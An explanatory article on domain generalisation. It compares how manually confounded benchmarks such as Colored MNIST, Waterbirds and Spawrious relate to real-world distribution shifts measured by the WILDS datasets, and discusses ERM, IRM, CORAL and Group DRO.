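# How well manually confounded benchmarks predict performance on real-world distribution shifts: the evidence from WILDS

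## What is domain generalisation, and what would it mean for a benchmark to predict it?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source it was not trained on. The sources may be hospitals, cameras, countries or anything else that affects the data in its own way. Researchers have proposed many training methods for this, and they often test them on datasets that contain a deliberately added misleading cue. A method that does well on these datasets may or may not do well at a real new hospital, and whether it does depends partly on what counts as doing well.

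### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a set of ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications. One contains 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The team cut the slides into about 450,000 small square patches, and the classifier has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue.

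They trained a neural network on patches from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose the training settings, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its patches looked the most distinctive. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the fifth. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The tumours look the same at the fifth hospital, but hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work on similar data attributes most of the variation between hospitals to the stain.

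The fifth hospital's slides might also be inherently harder to classify. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and retested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The results were noisy, with a standard deviation across ten training runs of 6.3 points before the change and 9.8 after. But a 12-point rise is about three standard errors, so the shift seems to account for a good part of the drop. The 93.2% is probably a little high, because those held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches.

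### Domains as ingredients of a mixture

Koh and colleagues describe cases like this with one piece of notation. A domain $d$ is a source of data with its own fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Training data and test data are both mixtures of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$. In the tumour case, three hospitals share all the training weight, and the fifth hospital has a training weight of 0 and a test weight of 1.

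In domain generalisation, the training and test data have no domains in common. The usual score is average accuracy on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and only the proportions change. For example, a filter for toxic comments may be trained on few comments that mention a particular minority group, but its designers want it to work on those comments too. The usual score for subpopulation shift is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

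Researchers score the worst group because its accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that a change in group proportions can produce. Suppose a model is right on 95% of a group that makes up 90% of the data and on 60% of the remaining 10%. Its average accuracy is 91.5%. If the small group grows to half of the data, the same model's average falls to 77.5%. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can never fall below that of the worst group. This limit does not apply to a domain outside the mixture, where accuracy may be lower.

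Some real problems involve both kinds of shift. In one WILDS dataset of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images (new domains) but from the same regions of the world (old domains in new proportions).

In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) illustrate the problem with blood cell classification, where each patient is a domain and the classifier has to work on patients it has never seen. They distinguish this from domain adaptation, in which the learner gets data from the target domain, usually without labels, and adjusts to it. Adaptation has to be repeated for every new patient. Domain generalisation avoids this, but because the learner has no data from the test domain, it must assume that something stays the same across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) stress in *In Search of Lost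 Domain Generalization* that nobody can test such an assumption in advance, and that each method makes a different one.

In-distribution (ID) evaluation tests a model on data like its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation tests it on shifted data. The 93.2% above is an ID figure and the 70.3% is an OOD figure.

### Cues that stop working

Some OOD failures happen because a model relies on a spurious correlation. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can score well by sorting green from beige, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

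They also give a numerical example, which shows how such cues can reduce training error. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$, the quantity to predict, be $X_1$ plus fresh noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. A least-squares fit on both inputs puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and the expected squared error is 0.91. Using $X_1$ alone gives an error of 10, so choosing by ID error would always favour the rule that relies on $X_2$. But with $\sigma^2 = 20$ the best weights move to 0.05 and 0.95, whereas the fit on $X_1$ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both settings. This change in the weights is the only sign in the training data that the two-input rule may fail elsewhere. If something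 in a new setting forces $X_2$ to a million, the two-input rule is off by nearly a million and the rule on $X_1$ is no worse than before.

In a manually confounded benchmark, researchers deliberately tie a known cue to the label in the training data and then change that tie in the test data. The cue is the digit's colour in Colored MNIST and the background behind the bird in Waterbirds. A natural shift arises from how people collected the data, without anyone editing or selecting examples to plant a cue. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly broader definition, which counts a shift as natural if the images are unmodified, even when someone has selected them because they fool a standard network. The narrower definition suits the present question better, because selecting images can plant a cue just as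 editing them can.

Natural shifts can also contain spurious correlations. A fixed wildlife camera photographs the same few species in front of the same trees, which creates a correlation between species and background that nobody designed. "Natural" and "confounded" therefore describe how a shift arose, not what a model must do to perform well under it.

### ERM and three alternatives

The default way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples, a model $f$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong each prediction is, ERM looks for the model with the smallest average loss:

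$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

ERM pools the data from all domains and ignores which domain each example came from. In the numerical example, pooling equal amounts of data from the two settings gives weights of about 0.06 and 0.94, so the model relies almost entirely on the after-effect.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses the domain labels to detect this instability. It treats a model as a feature extractor followed by a classifier, and looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Doing this exactly requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the practical version adds a penalty to the training loss instead. For each domain, the penalty is the squared gradient of that domain's loss with respect to a dummy multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. A large gradient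 means that rescaling the output would improve the fit in that domain, so the shared classifier is not optimal there.

CORAL penalises differences in feature statistics between domains. Sun and Saenko (2016) designed it for domain adaptation in *Deep CORAL*, matching the covariances of a network's features between a labelled source and an unlabelled target. The version in WILDS and in DomainBed, the test-bed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for comparing such methods, matches both means and covariances across the training domains. A network that maps every input to a single point would incur no penalty, so CORAL also trains on the ordinary loss. Arjovsky and colleagues object to all feature-matching methods because a genuine cause may vary in frequency from place to place. If one hospital sees more advanced cancers than another, features that track the cancer ought to differ between the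 two, and forcing them to match discards useful information.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps the ordinary loss but minimises it for the worst group in place of the average:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ stands for the training examples in group $g$. The method needs a group label for every training example, and the network must be kept from memorising its training set. If a large network memorises the set, the loss is near zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to improve in the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, saw this on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and blond men were rare. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of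 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while ERM had 37.8%. Group DRO's guarantee covers mixtures of the training groups, which fits subpopulation shift, but it may not hold at a new hospital.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Researchers still test methods of this kind on confounded benchmarks. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), for instance, tests its training method on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, the celebrity faces and a synthetic set of dogs on shifting backgrounds. A reader might infer any of three things about a natural shift from a good score on these benchmarks.

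One possible prediction is the accuracy level, meaning that a method scoring 85% on the benchmark would also score about 85% at the new hospital. There is little reason to expect this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews a study in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known image classification benchmark, by the original recipe. Models scored 11% to 14% worse on the new images. If accuracy drops this much on a careful copy of the same test set, we should not expect it to stay the same when a method moves from painted digits to pathology.

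A benchmark could also predict the ranking of methods, so that the best method on the benchmark is also the best at the hospital. Freiesleben and Zezulka find much better support for predicting rankings, which held on the rebuilt ImageNet. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026), algorithm rankings agreed 76% to 92% of the time, both between randomly generated and clinically meaningful prediction tasks and across datasets. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for sorting texts by subject, ranked 24 models in much the same order as two natural collections did, though those two agreed more closely with each other. However, none of these benchmarks plants a cue that later misleads the model, and many of the models tested differ greatly in general quality, which makes a stable order more likely. Rankings are less stable on benchmarks for spurious correlations.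 *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that the best method on Waterbirds is the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

Finally, a benchmark could predict the gain over ERM. If a method beats ERM by ten points on the benchmark, it will beat ERM by about ten points at the hospital. Taori and colleagues measure such gains with relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data with some intervention, minus its accuracy on the same data without it. This comparison is needed because a method can shrink the ID–OOD drop while lowering OOD accuracy. On one set of video frames, networks hardened against tiny adversarial changes were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their ID accuracy. Yet the hardened versions of ResNet-50, a common architecture, were 8.5 points less accurate on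 those frames than the ordinary version.

An invented example shows how the meanings come apart.

| Method | Accuracy, confounded benchmark | Accuracy, new hospital | Gain over ERM, benchmark | Gain over ERM, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 69% | – | – |
| Method A | 80% | 71% | +20 | +2 |
| Method B | 70% | 70% | +10 | +1 |

The ranking transfers perfectly. The level is exactly right for method B, and the three methods average 70% in both places, but the gain shrinks to a tenth of its size. If the hospital figures had been 40%, 60% and 50%, every benchmark level would have been 20 points too high, but both gains would have been exactly right. If all the levels carry over, so do the gains, and if all the gains carry over, so does the ranking. However, the ranking can carry over without the gains, and the gains without the levels.

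For someone choosing a method, the gain over ERM matters most. ERM is already available and needs no extra work, whereas the alternatives need domain or group labels and more tuning, and can do harm. In the invented case, the benchmark would have suggested a 20-point gain from method A, but the actual gain would have been two. A ranking that includes ERM at least gives the direction of each gain, but not whether the gain is large enough to justify the extra work. Rankings may be enough for a research field that wants to know whether its methods are improving, as Freiesleben and Zezulka argue for ImageNet. Levels matter to someone deciding whether a system is safe to switch on, but that person needs test data from the hospital in question anyway. Published comparisons often bear on only one of levels, rankings and gains, so it is worth checking which.

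Small gains are also hard to detect. If results varied between runs as much as they do on the real tumour data, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, even ten runs per method would not reliably separate 69% from 71%, and the order of the three methods could easily change on a repeat. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) describes an existing score that tries to allow for this. A method earns +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, 0 if it is within the bar and −1 if it is below, and the points are summed across datasets. This guards against mistaking noise for progress, but a method that beats ERM by 20 points earns the same +1 as one that barely clears the error bar.

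## How are manually confounded benchmarks built, and what do they test?

To test whether a method ignores a misleading cue, researchers need data in which they know the cue and how strongly it misleads. They can rarely find such data, so they create it.

### Colored MNIST, step by step

MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem to test whether IRM could pick out a stable cue when a stronger but unstable one was available. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%, so someone who read every digit correctly would still be wrong on about a quarter of the images. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label on 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

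A classifier that uses only shape is therefore right on at most 75% of images in every domain. One that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images, the average of 90% and 80%, and on 10% of the test images.

Using shape as well as colour does not raise training accuracy, because colour is more often right when the two point to different labels. Across the pooled training data, colour is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of images, while shape is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%. The most accurate classifier for the training data therefore uses only colour, and at test it does far worse than random guessing.

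IRM can detect the problem because the two training domains differ. A classifier that uses only colour should be 90% confident in one domain and 80% in the other, so no single colour-only classifier is optimal in both. One that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both. IRM therefore penalises the use of colour but not shape. The original results, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
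|---|---|---|
| Colour rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that colour alone would give, which suggests that the network memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy is a little above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it must have used shape on some images. IRM's test accuracy was 50 points higher than ERM's and about 6 points lower than that of a network given only greyscale images.

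A rerun in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) gave similar results, with test accuracy of 14.0% for ERM and 65.6% for IRM. Fishr, a newer method that matches the variance of gradients across domains, reached 71.2%, about the same as the 71.0% from greyscale training in the same set-up. Methods therefore have little room left to improve on this dataset, although these figures come from a tuning procedure that uses test-domain performance.

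### Birds and dogs on the wrong backgrounds

Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues used to test Group DRO, combines birds cut from photographs in the CUB dataset with land or water backgrounds from the Places dataset. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the mismatched ones (landbirds on water, waterbirds on land) are rare in training. The dataset has 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images, and *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the imbalance in the test set differs from the imbalance in training.

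All four groups occur in training, so this is subpopulation shift, and researchers score it by worst-group accuracy. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports minority-group accuracy of 60% for ERM and 83% for Group DRO, which used a group label for every training image. Unlike in Colored MNIST, nobody flipped labels on purpose. The bird alone is enough to determine the label, but ERM still relies on the background.

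A high score on Waterbirds may also depend partly on which birds were pasted onto which background. The minority groups contain a particular mix of species, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed that mix without changing the backgrounds. Most methods lost worst-group accuracy. PDE, which had been slightly ahead on the original dataset, dropped by about 34.7%. The paper also tests methods on a version of the dataset with corrected labels, so some of the original labels were wrong.

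Some benchmarks use generated images, which let the designer control every scene. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a set of generated dog images in which the classifier has to name the breed and the background is the misleading cue. They objected that scores on some earlier benchmarks were already close to the maximum, and that most tied each class to a single cue. Spawrious has one-to-one ties, where each breed has its own usual background, and many-to-many ties, where a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds. For instance, two breeds might appear in either desert or jungle during training while two others appear on snow or a beach, and the test set would swap the two pairs of backgrounds. A background then narrows the answer only to two breeds.

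Each type of tie comes in easy, medium and hard versions. No method that Lynch and colleagues tried scored above 70% on the hardest, even with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The models' errors showed that they were relying on the backgrounds.

### The settings a designer controls

A designer can plant a cue without editing any image, by choosing which images to include. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) did this with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, using 13 pairs of objects that often occur together. For each pair, it drew training sets of 2,000 photographs, with each object appearing in half of them. Across these sets, the probability that the main object was present when the other was present ranged from 0.025 to 0.975. The designer can therefore adjust how strongly the two objects are correlated, but still has to check whether a model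 relies on the cue, because a strong correlation does not guarantee that it will.

If the confounder is perfectly correlated with the label in every training domain, the task can't be solved from the training data alone. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) considers a version of Colored MNIST in which label 0 is always red and label 1 always blue during training, and the colours swap at test. Nothing in the training data indicates whether the task is to distinguish digits or colours, so a method could get it right only by luck or through a built-in preference for shape.

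Results also depend on how easy each cue is to learn. Colour is easier to learn from a small image than the digit is. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped their roles, making colour the stable cue and the digit the unstable one. The weaknesses of IRM's practical version were more visible with the roles swapped. IRM's success on the standard dataset therefore depends partly on which cue the designers made unstable.

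The choice of training domains can change the result more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) added one domain to Colored MNIST and retrained the standard methods. Colour in the added domain agreed with the label 70% of the time in one experiment, the same direction of correlation as in the original training domains, and 20% of the time in another, the opposite direction. The table gives accuracy on the reversed domain, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

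| Colour–label agreement in training domains | Accuracy of colour rule in training | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 71.4% |

With the original two domains, IRM was 25 points ahead of Group DRO. When a third domain was added, in which the correlation between colour and label is reversed, IRM fell about 20 points behind Group DRO and was level with ERM. Colour's lower accuracy explains most of this. The third domain brings its average down to 63%, so shape becomes the better rule for the pooled data too, and ERM's training favours it. Group DRO's training favours shape more strongly, because a classifier that uses colour is right on only 20% of the images in the new domain, which makes that domain the worst group. Group DRO's accuracy of 71.4% is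 close to the 75% ceiling.

The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. Each figure comes from three trials, and Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the training settings using held-out data from the reversed domain. When the settings were chosen without that data, every standard method scored about 10% on the original version.

Ye and colleagues offer a way to describe how demanding a set of training domains is. Let $e$ be the share of images in a domain whose colour disagrees with the label. They define the variation of a feature as the largest difference, between any two domains, in how the feature is distributed within a class. For Colored MNIST they prove that moving from the training domains to all domains can multiply this variation by

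$$\frac{\max_{\text{all domains}} |e - e'|}{\max_{\text{training domains}} |e - e'|}$$

In the original version, $e$ is 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test, so the factor is 0.8/0.1 = 8. A feature that looks nearly stable in training can be eight times less stable at test. Adding the domain with 70% agreement to training lowers the factor to 4, and adding the domain with 20% agreement lowers it to about 1.1. Ye and colleagues use this factor to bound how much worse a classifier can do outside its training domains. The factor does not predict how any particular method will perform, and ERM did worse when it fell from 8 to 4.

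Training on domains that differ in the cue does not always teach a model to ignore it, either. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each of two labels two possible colours, mixed 60:40 in one training domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a network trained on greyscale images solved the task.

Finally, the designer decides what happens to the cue at test. In Colored MNIST its correlation with the label reverses, but the cue could also take values that never occurred in training. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, made a version with five domains, each with its own random colour for every digit, where a colour is a list of 50 numbers. Most methods made the training domains look alike in the network's internal features, but unseen domains remained easy to tell apart,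 and error on them was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that directly penalises information about the domain in those features. At the right penalty strength, its error on unseen domains fell to 9%, the same as on its training data.

### What a good score establishes

When researchers plant a cue themselves, they can know how well a classifier could do without it. On Colored MNIST, the best possible score without colour is 75%, and a network trained on greyscale images shows what is achievable in practice. If a method scores 67%, researchers can measure the shortfall and attribute it to colour, because nothing else changed. At the fifth hospital in the WILDS tumour data, nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do, and the staining, patients and equipment may all differ.

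A good score shows that a method can ignore a cue that the designers know about, have isolated and have reversed. Each of these conditions helps the method. Group DRO, for example, needs group labels, which can't be assigned until someone knows that the background matters. When *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* trained Group DRO on Waterbirds with group labels for only some of the images, its minority-group accuracy was about 44%, compared with 60% for ERM.

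Changing only one thing between domains makes it harder to tell methods apart. Arjovsky and colleagues note that some feature-matching methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits is the same in every domain. These methods would fail if the mix changed too. Methods that rest on different assumptions can therefore get the same score, and the benchmark gives no indication of which assumption would hold at a new hospital.

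Reversal is an extreme change, and it favours methods that drop the cue entirely. On Colored MNIST, a cue that weakened from 90% to 80% agreement would still be worth using, since shape alone gives 75%. Salaudeen and Koyejo created a similar reversal using pictures of objects in different styles. In one domain, urban objects came from cartoons and the rest from paintings; in another, the sources were swapped. ERM scored 31% and 43% on these two domains. It scored 98% on photographs after training on both, since style did not reliably predict the label across the combined data.

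### Spurious cues found in real photographs

This method does not work well for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They learn from enormous collections of images and text, so researchers cannot simply skew the training set and then reverse the skew. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead worked backwards from the models' mistakes.

One benchmark was built from the errors of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then judged which of these errors came from a spurious cue, leaving 1,717 candidates, and human reviewers accepted 194. For example, a model may see a person holding an umbrella in sunshine and answer that it is raining.

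To confirm that the cue caused the error, the team used an image generator to make ten images with the cue and ten without it for each question. They kept a question only if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the images with the cue. This left 124 different cues, each with one real image and ten generated ones.

Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. On the real images, the best score was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On the generated images with the planted cue, the best score was 51.45%, from OpenAI's o4-mini. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. All 15 had been released by early 2025, so newer systems may do considerably better.

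The scores on real images probably exaggerate how often cues mislead models. The benchmark includes these questions because GPT-4o had failed them, and other models are likely to share some of its mistakes. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the real images but 47.0% on the generated ones. The generated images were also filtered, so the gap between scores on them and on ordinary questions reflects both the cue and the selection.

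SpuriVerse allows a rare comparison between a cue that occurred naturally and a planted version of the same cue. The planted versions were easier for all 15 models, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the generated scenes being simpler. They preserved a good part of the models' order, but the match was far from exact. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, is about 0.47, or 0.71 without GPT-4o, whose errors supplied the questions.

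Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. Warning them about spurious features helped more, raising GPT-4o from 16% to 42% on the real images, though the best result for any model was 52%. Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller open models on some of the cues and tested them on others. After training on the generated pictures, Llama-3.2-11B rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on real images with unfamiliar cues, and Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The test set held only about 25 real images, but the gains are too large to be explained by the small sample.

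After fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, even when it was correct, because the answer the cue suggested was always wrong in the fine-tuning data. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the accuracy Llama had lost on them, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar cues fell back to 71.2%.

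## How does WILDS measure real-world shifts, and how large are the drops?

Koh and colleagues built WILDS because they doubted that results on datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds would carry over to the shifts that pathologists, ecologists and crop scientists face. Robustness to one shift does not always bring robustness to another, and they cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. They therefore worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that cause problems in practice, and adapted data that those specialists had already collected.

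### Three conditions for entry

To be included in WILDS, a dataset had to have a realistic shift that substantially reduced a standard model's performance. Its training data also had to offer what Koh and colleagues call leverage, meaning something a method could use to learn to handle the shift.

WILDS judges realism separately for the data, the task and its metric, and the train/test split, because a dataset can be realistic in one respect and not in another. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on daytime photographs and tested at night would use real photographs but an artificial split, since anyone building such a detector would include night photographs in training. Conservationists often care most about rare species, but average accuracy mostly reflects the common ones, so the camera-trap dataset uses macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications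 of that species that are right with the share of that species' photographs that it recognises. Macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with ten thousand.

Koh and colleagues required training data from several domains, with a domain label on each example, because no method can prepare for an arbitrary change. Some datasets have far more training domains than others. The camera-trap data has 243 cameras and the molecule data has 44,930 scaffolds (groups of molecules with similar structure), but the tumour data has only three hospitals.

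| Dataset | Task | Domains | Number of domains | Metric | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal species in a photograph | Cameras | 323 | Macro F1 | Domain generalisation |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in a tissue patch | Hospitals | 5 | Average accuracy | Domain generalisation |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received | Experimental batches | 51 | Average accuracy | Domain generalisation |
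| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict 128 biological activities of a molecule | Scaffolds | 120,084 | Average precision | Domain generalisation |
| GlobalWheat | Find the heads of wheat plants in field images | Imaging sessions | 47 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | Domain generalisation |
| CivilComments | Flag toxic online comments | Groups by identity mentioned and toxicity | 16 | Worst-group accuracy | Subpopulation shift |
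| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | Years and world regions | 16 × 5 | Worst-region accuracy | Both |
| PovertyMap | Estimate a village's wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | 23 × 2 | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Both |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewers | 2,586 | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Both |
| Py150 | Predict the next token of Python code | Code repositories | 8,421 | Accuracy on class and method names | Both |

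The number of Amazon reviewers is uncertain, because Koh and colleagues give 2,586 in one place and 5,008 for the training set alone in another. Average precision, the metric for molecules, is higher when a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones, which suits a dataset where only 1.4% of the labels are positive.

The four datasets marked "both" test models on new domains and score them on a part of the data where they tend to do badly. Py150, for example, tests on repositories absent from training and scores only class and method names. Programmers mostly use code completion for these names, and a score over all tokens would mainly measure how well a model predicts punctuation.

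### What to compare the OOD score with

Measuring a drop requires an ID score to compare with the OOD score. Researchers usually get one by testing the same model on held-out data from its training domains, which Koh and colleagues call a train-to-train comparison. This avoids training a second model, but some or all of the drop may occur because the new domain is harder, as the fifth hospital might have been in the tumour data.

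In the wheat dataset, the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America and Australia. Wheat grows more densely in some fields than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart in any region. The model scored 77.1% on held-out European images and 51.2% on the test regions, an apparent drop of 26 points.

Koh and colleagues then moved half of the images from each test session into the training set, removed the same number of European images, and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mixed set, which they call mixed-to-test, scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the original model on the same images. The shift therefore accounts for about 14 points, and the rest of the apparent drop comes from the test regions being harder.

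Difficulty and shift vary independently across individual sessions. In Saskatoon, Canada, the original model, trained only on Europe, scored 77.1%, close to the mixed model's 78.3%. In one session in Kansas, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 73.3% when the training data included images from there. In a session in Maricopa, in the United States, it rose from 16.0% to only 34.7%. The photographs from Maricopa have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the wheat heads.

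Mixed-to-test may underestimate the drop, because the model has to fit the old and new domains at once and so may do worse than one trained only on the new domain. Koh and colleagues would ideally train and test entirely on the new domain, but that takes as much labelled data from it as the original training set contains, and none of the ten datasets has enough.

Train-to-train comparisons can also make a drop look too small. On RxRx1, the train-to-train score was 35.9% and the OOD score was 29.9%, but the mixed-to-test score was 39.8%, which widened the gap from 6 points to almost 10. The held-out data from the training batches contained slightly more of a cell type that is hard for the model to classify. Both ID scores may be somewhat too high, because RxRx1 has two images of each well of cells, and in both comparisons the model was trained on one and tested on the other.

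When many domains are split at random, the training and test domains should be about equally hard. Koh and colleagues relied on this for iWildCam and Py150, where they ran only train-to-train comparisons. But random splits can still differ in difficulty: on iWildCam, the same model had a macro F1 of 37.4 on the 32 validation cameras and 31.0 on the 48 test cameras, partly because different species appear in the two sets.

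The molecule dataset needed another approach, because each scaffold in its test set has only one molecule and so cannot be divided between training and test. Koh and colleagues split all the molecules at random and retrained. This comparison probably understates the effect of the shift, since many molecules in the random test set also have scaffolds that do not appear in training.

For CivilComments and Amazon, WILDS compares the model's score on the part of the data where it does worst with its average score over all the data. This average comparison needs no retraining, but it is the least able to distinguish a drop caused by the shift from one caused by harder examples, as the results below show.

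### How large the drops are

The table gives results for ERM with standard networks for each kind of data. All figures are percentages except PovertyMap's, which are correlations.

| Dataset | Comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
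| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps are large compared with the variation between training runs, which is mostly between 0 and 2 points. The variation is larger for Camelyon17, at about 6 points, and for the worst group in CivilComments, at 3.6. PovertyMap's figures have a standard deviation of 0.06, but that comes from using five different sets of test countries, some harder than others. IRM, CORAL and Group DRO closed none of these gaps.

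ERM did far worse than guessing on the Colored MNIST test set, but none of the WILDS scores is worse than guessing. The WILDS models lose part of what they learned, but the rest still helps them predict correctly.

Ranking the datasets by gap size would be misleading, because the metrics differ and WILDS chose each one to be demanding. On iWildCam, average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, so the 16-point drop in macro F1 mostly reflects rare species. On Py150, the gap was 4.9 points over all tokens and 7.5 on class and method names.

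The way researchers choose training settings also affects the gap. Koh and colleagues used a validation set from domains used for neither training nor testing, such as a fourth hospital, because they wanted good OOD performance. This lowers the ID scores slightly. The choice makes little difference on most datasets, but on Camelyon17, choosing settings by accuracy on the training hospitals gave 98.7% ID and 65.8% OOD, a gap of 33 points compared with 23 in the table.

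CivilComments has the largest gap and the least clear explanation. The original worry was that classifiers treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues grouped the comments by which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic, then scored the worst of the 16 groups. ERM had trouble with toxic comments in general, which are the minority. It recognised only 57.4% of toxic comments that mention one of the smaller religions, for instance. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally during training raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%, so a good part of the gap comes from the shortage of toxic examples. Some groups may also be harder to label, because annotators may disagree more about them. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training on one group alone, because the groups are too small. Comments that mention Black people, for example,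 make up less than 4% of the training data.

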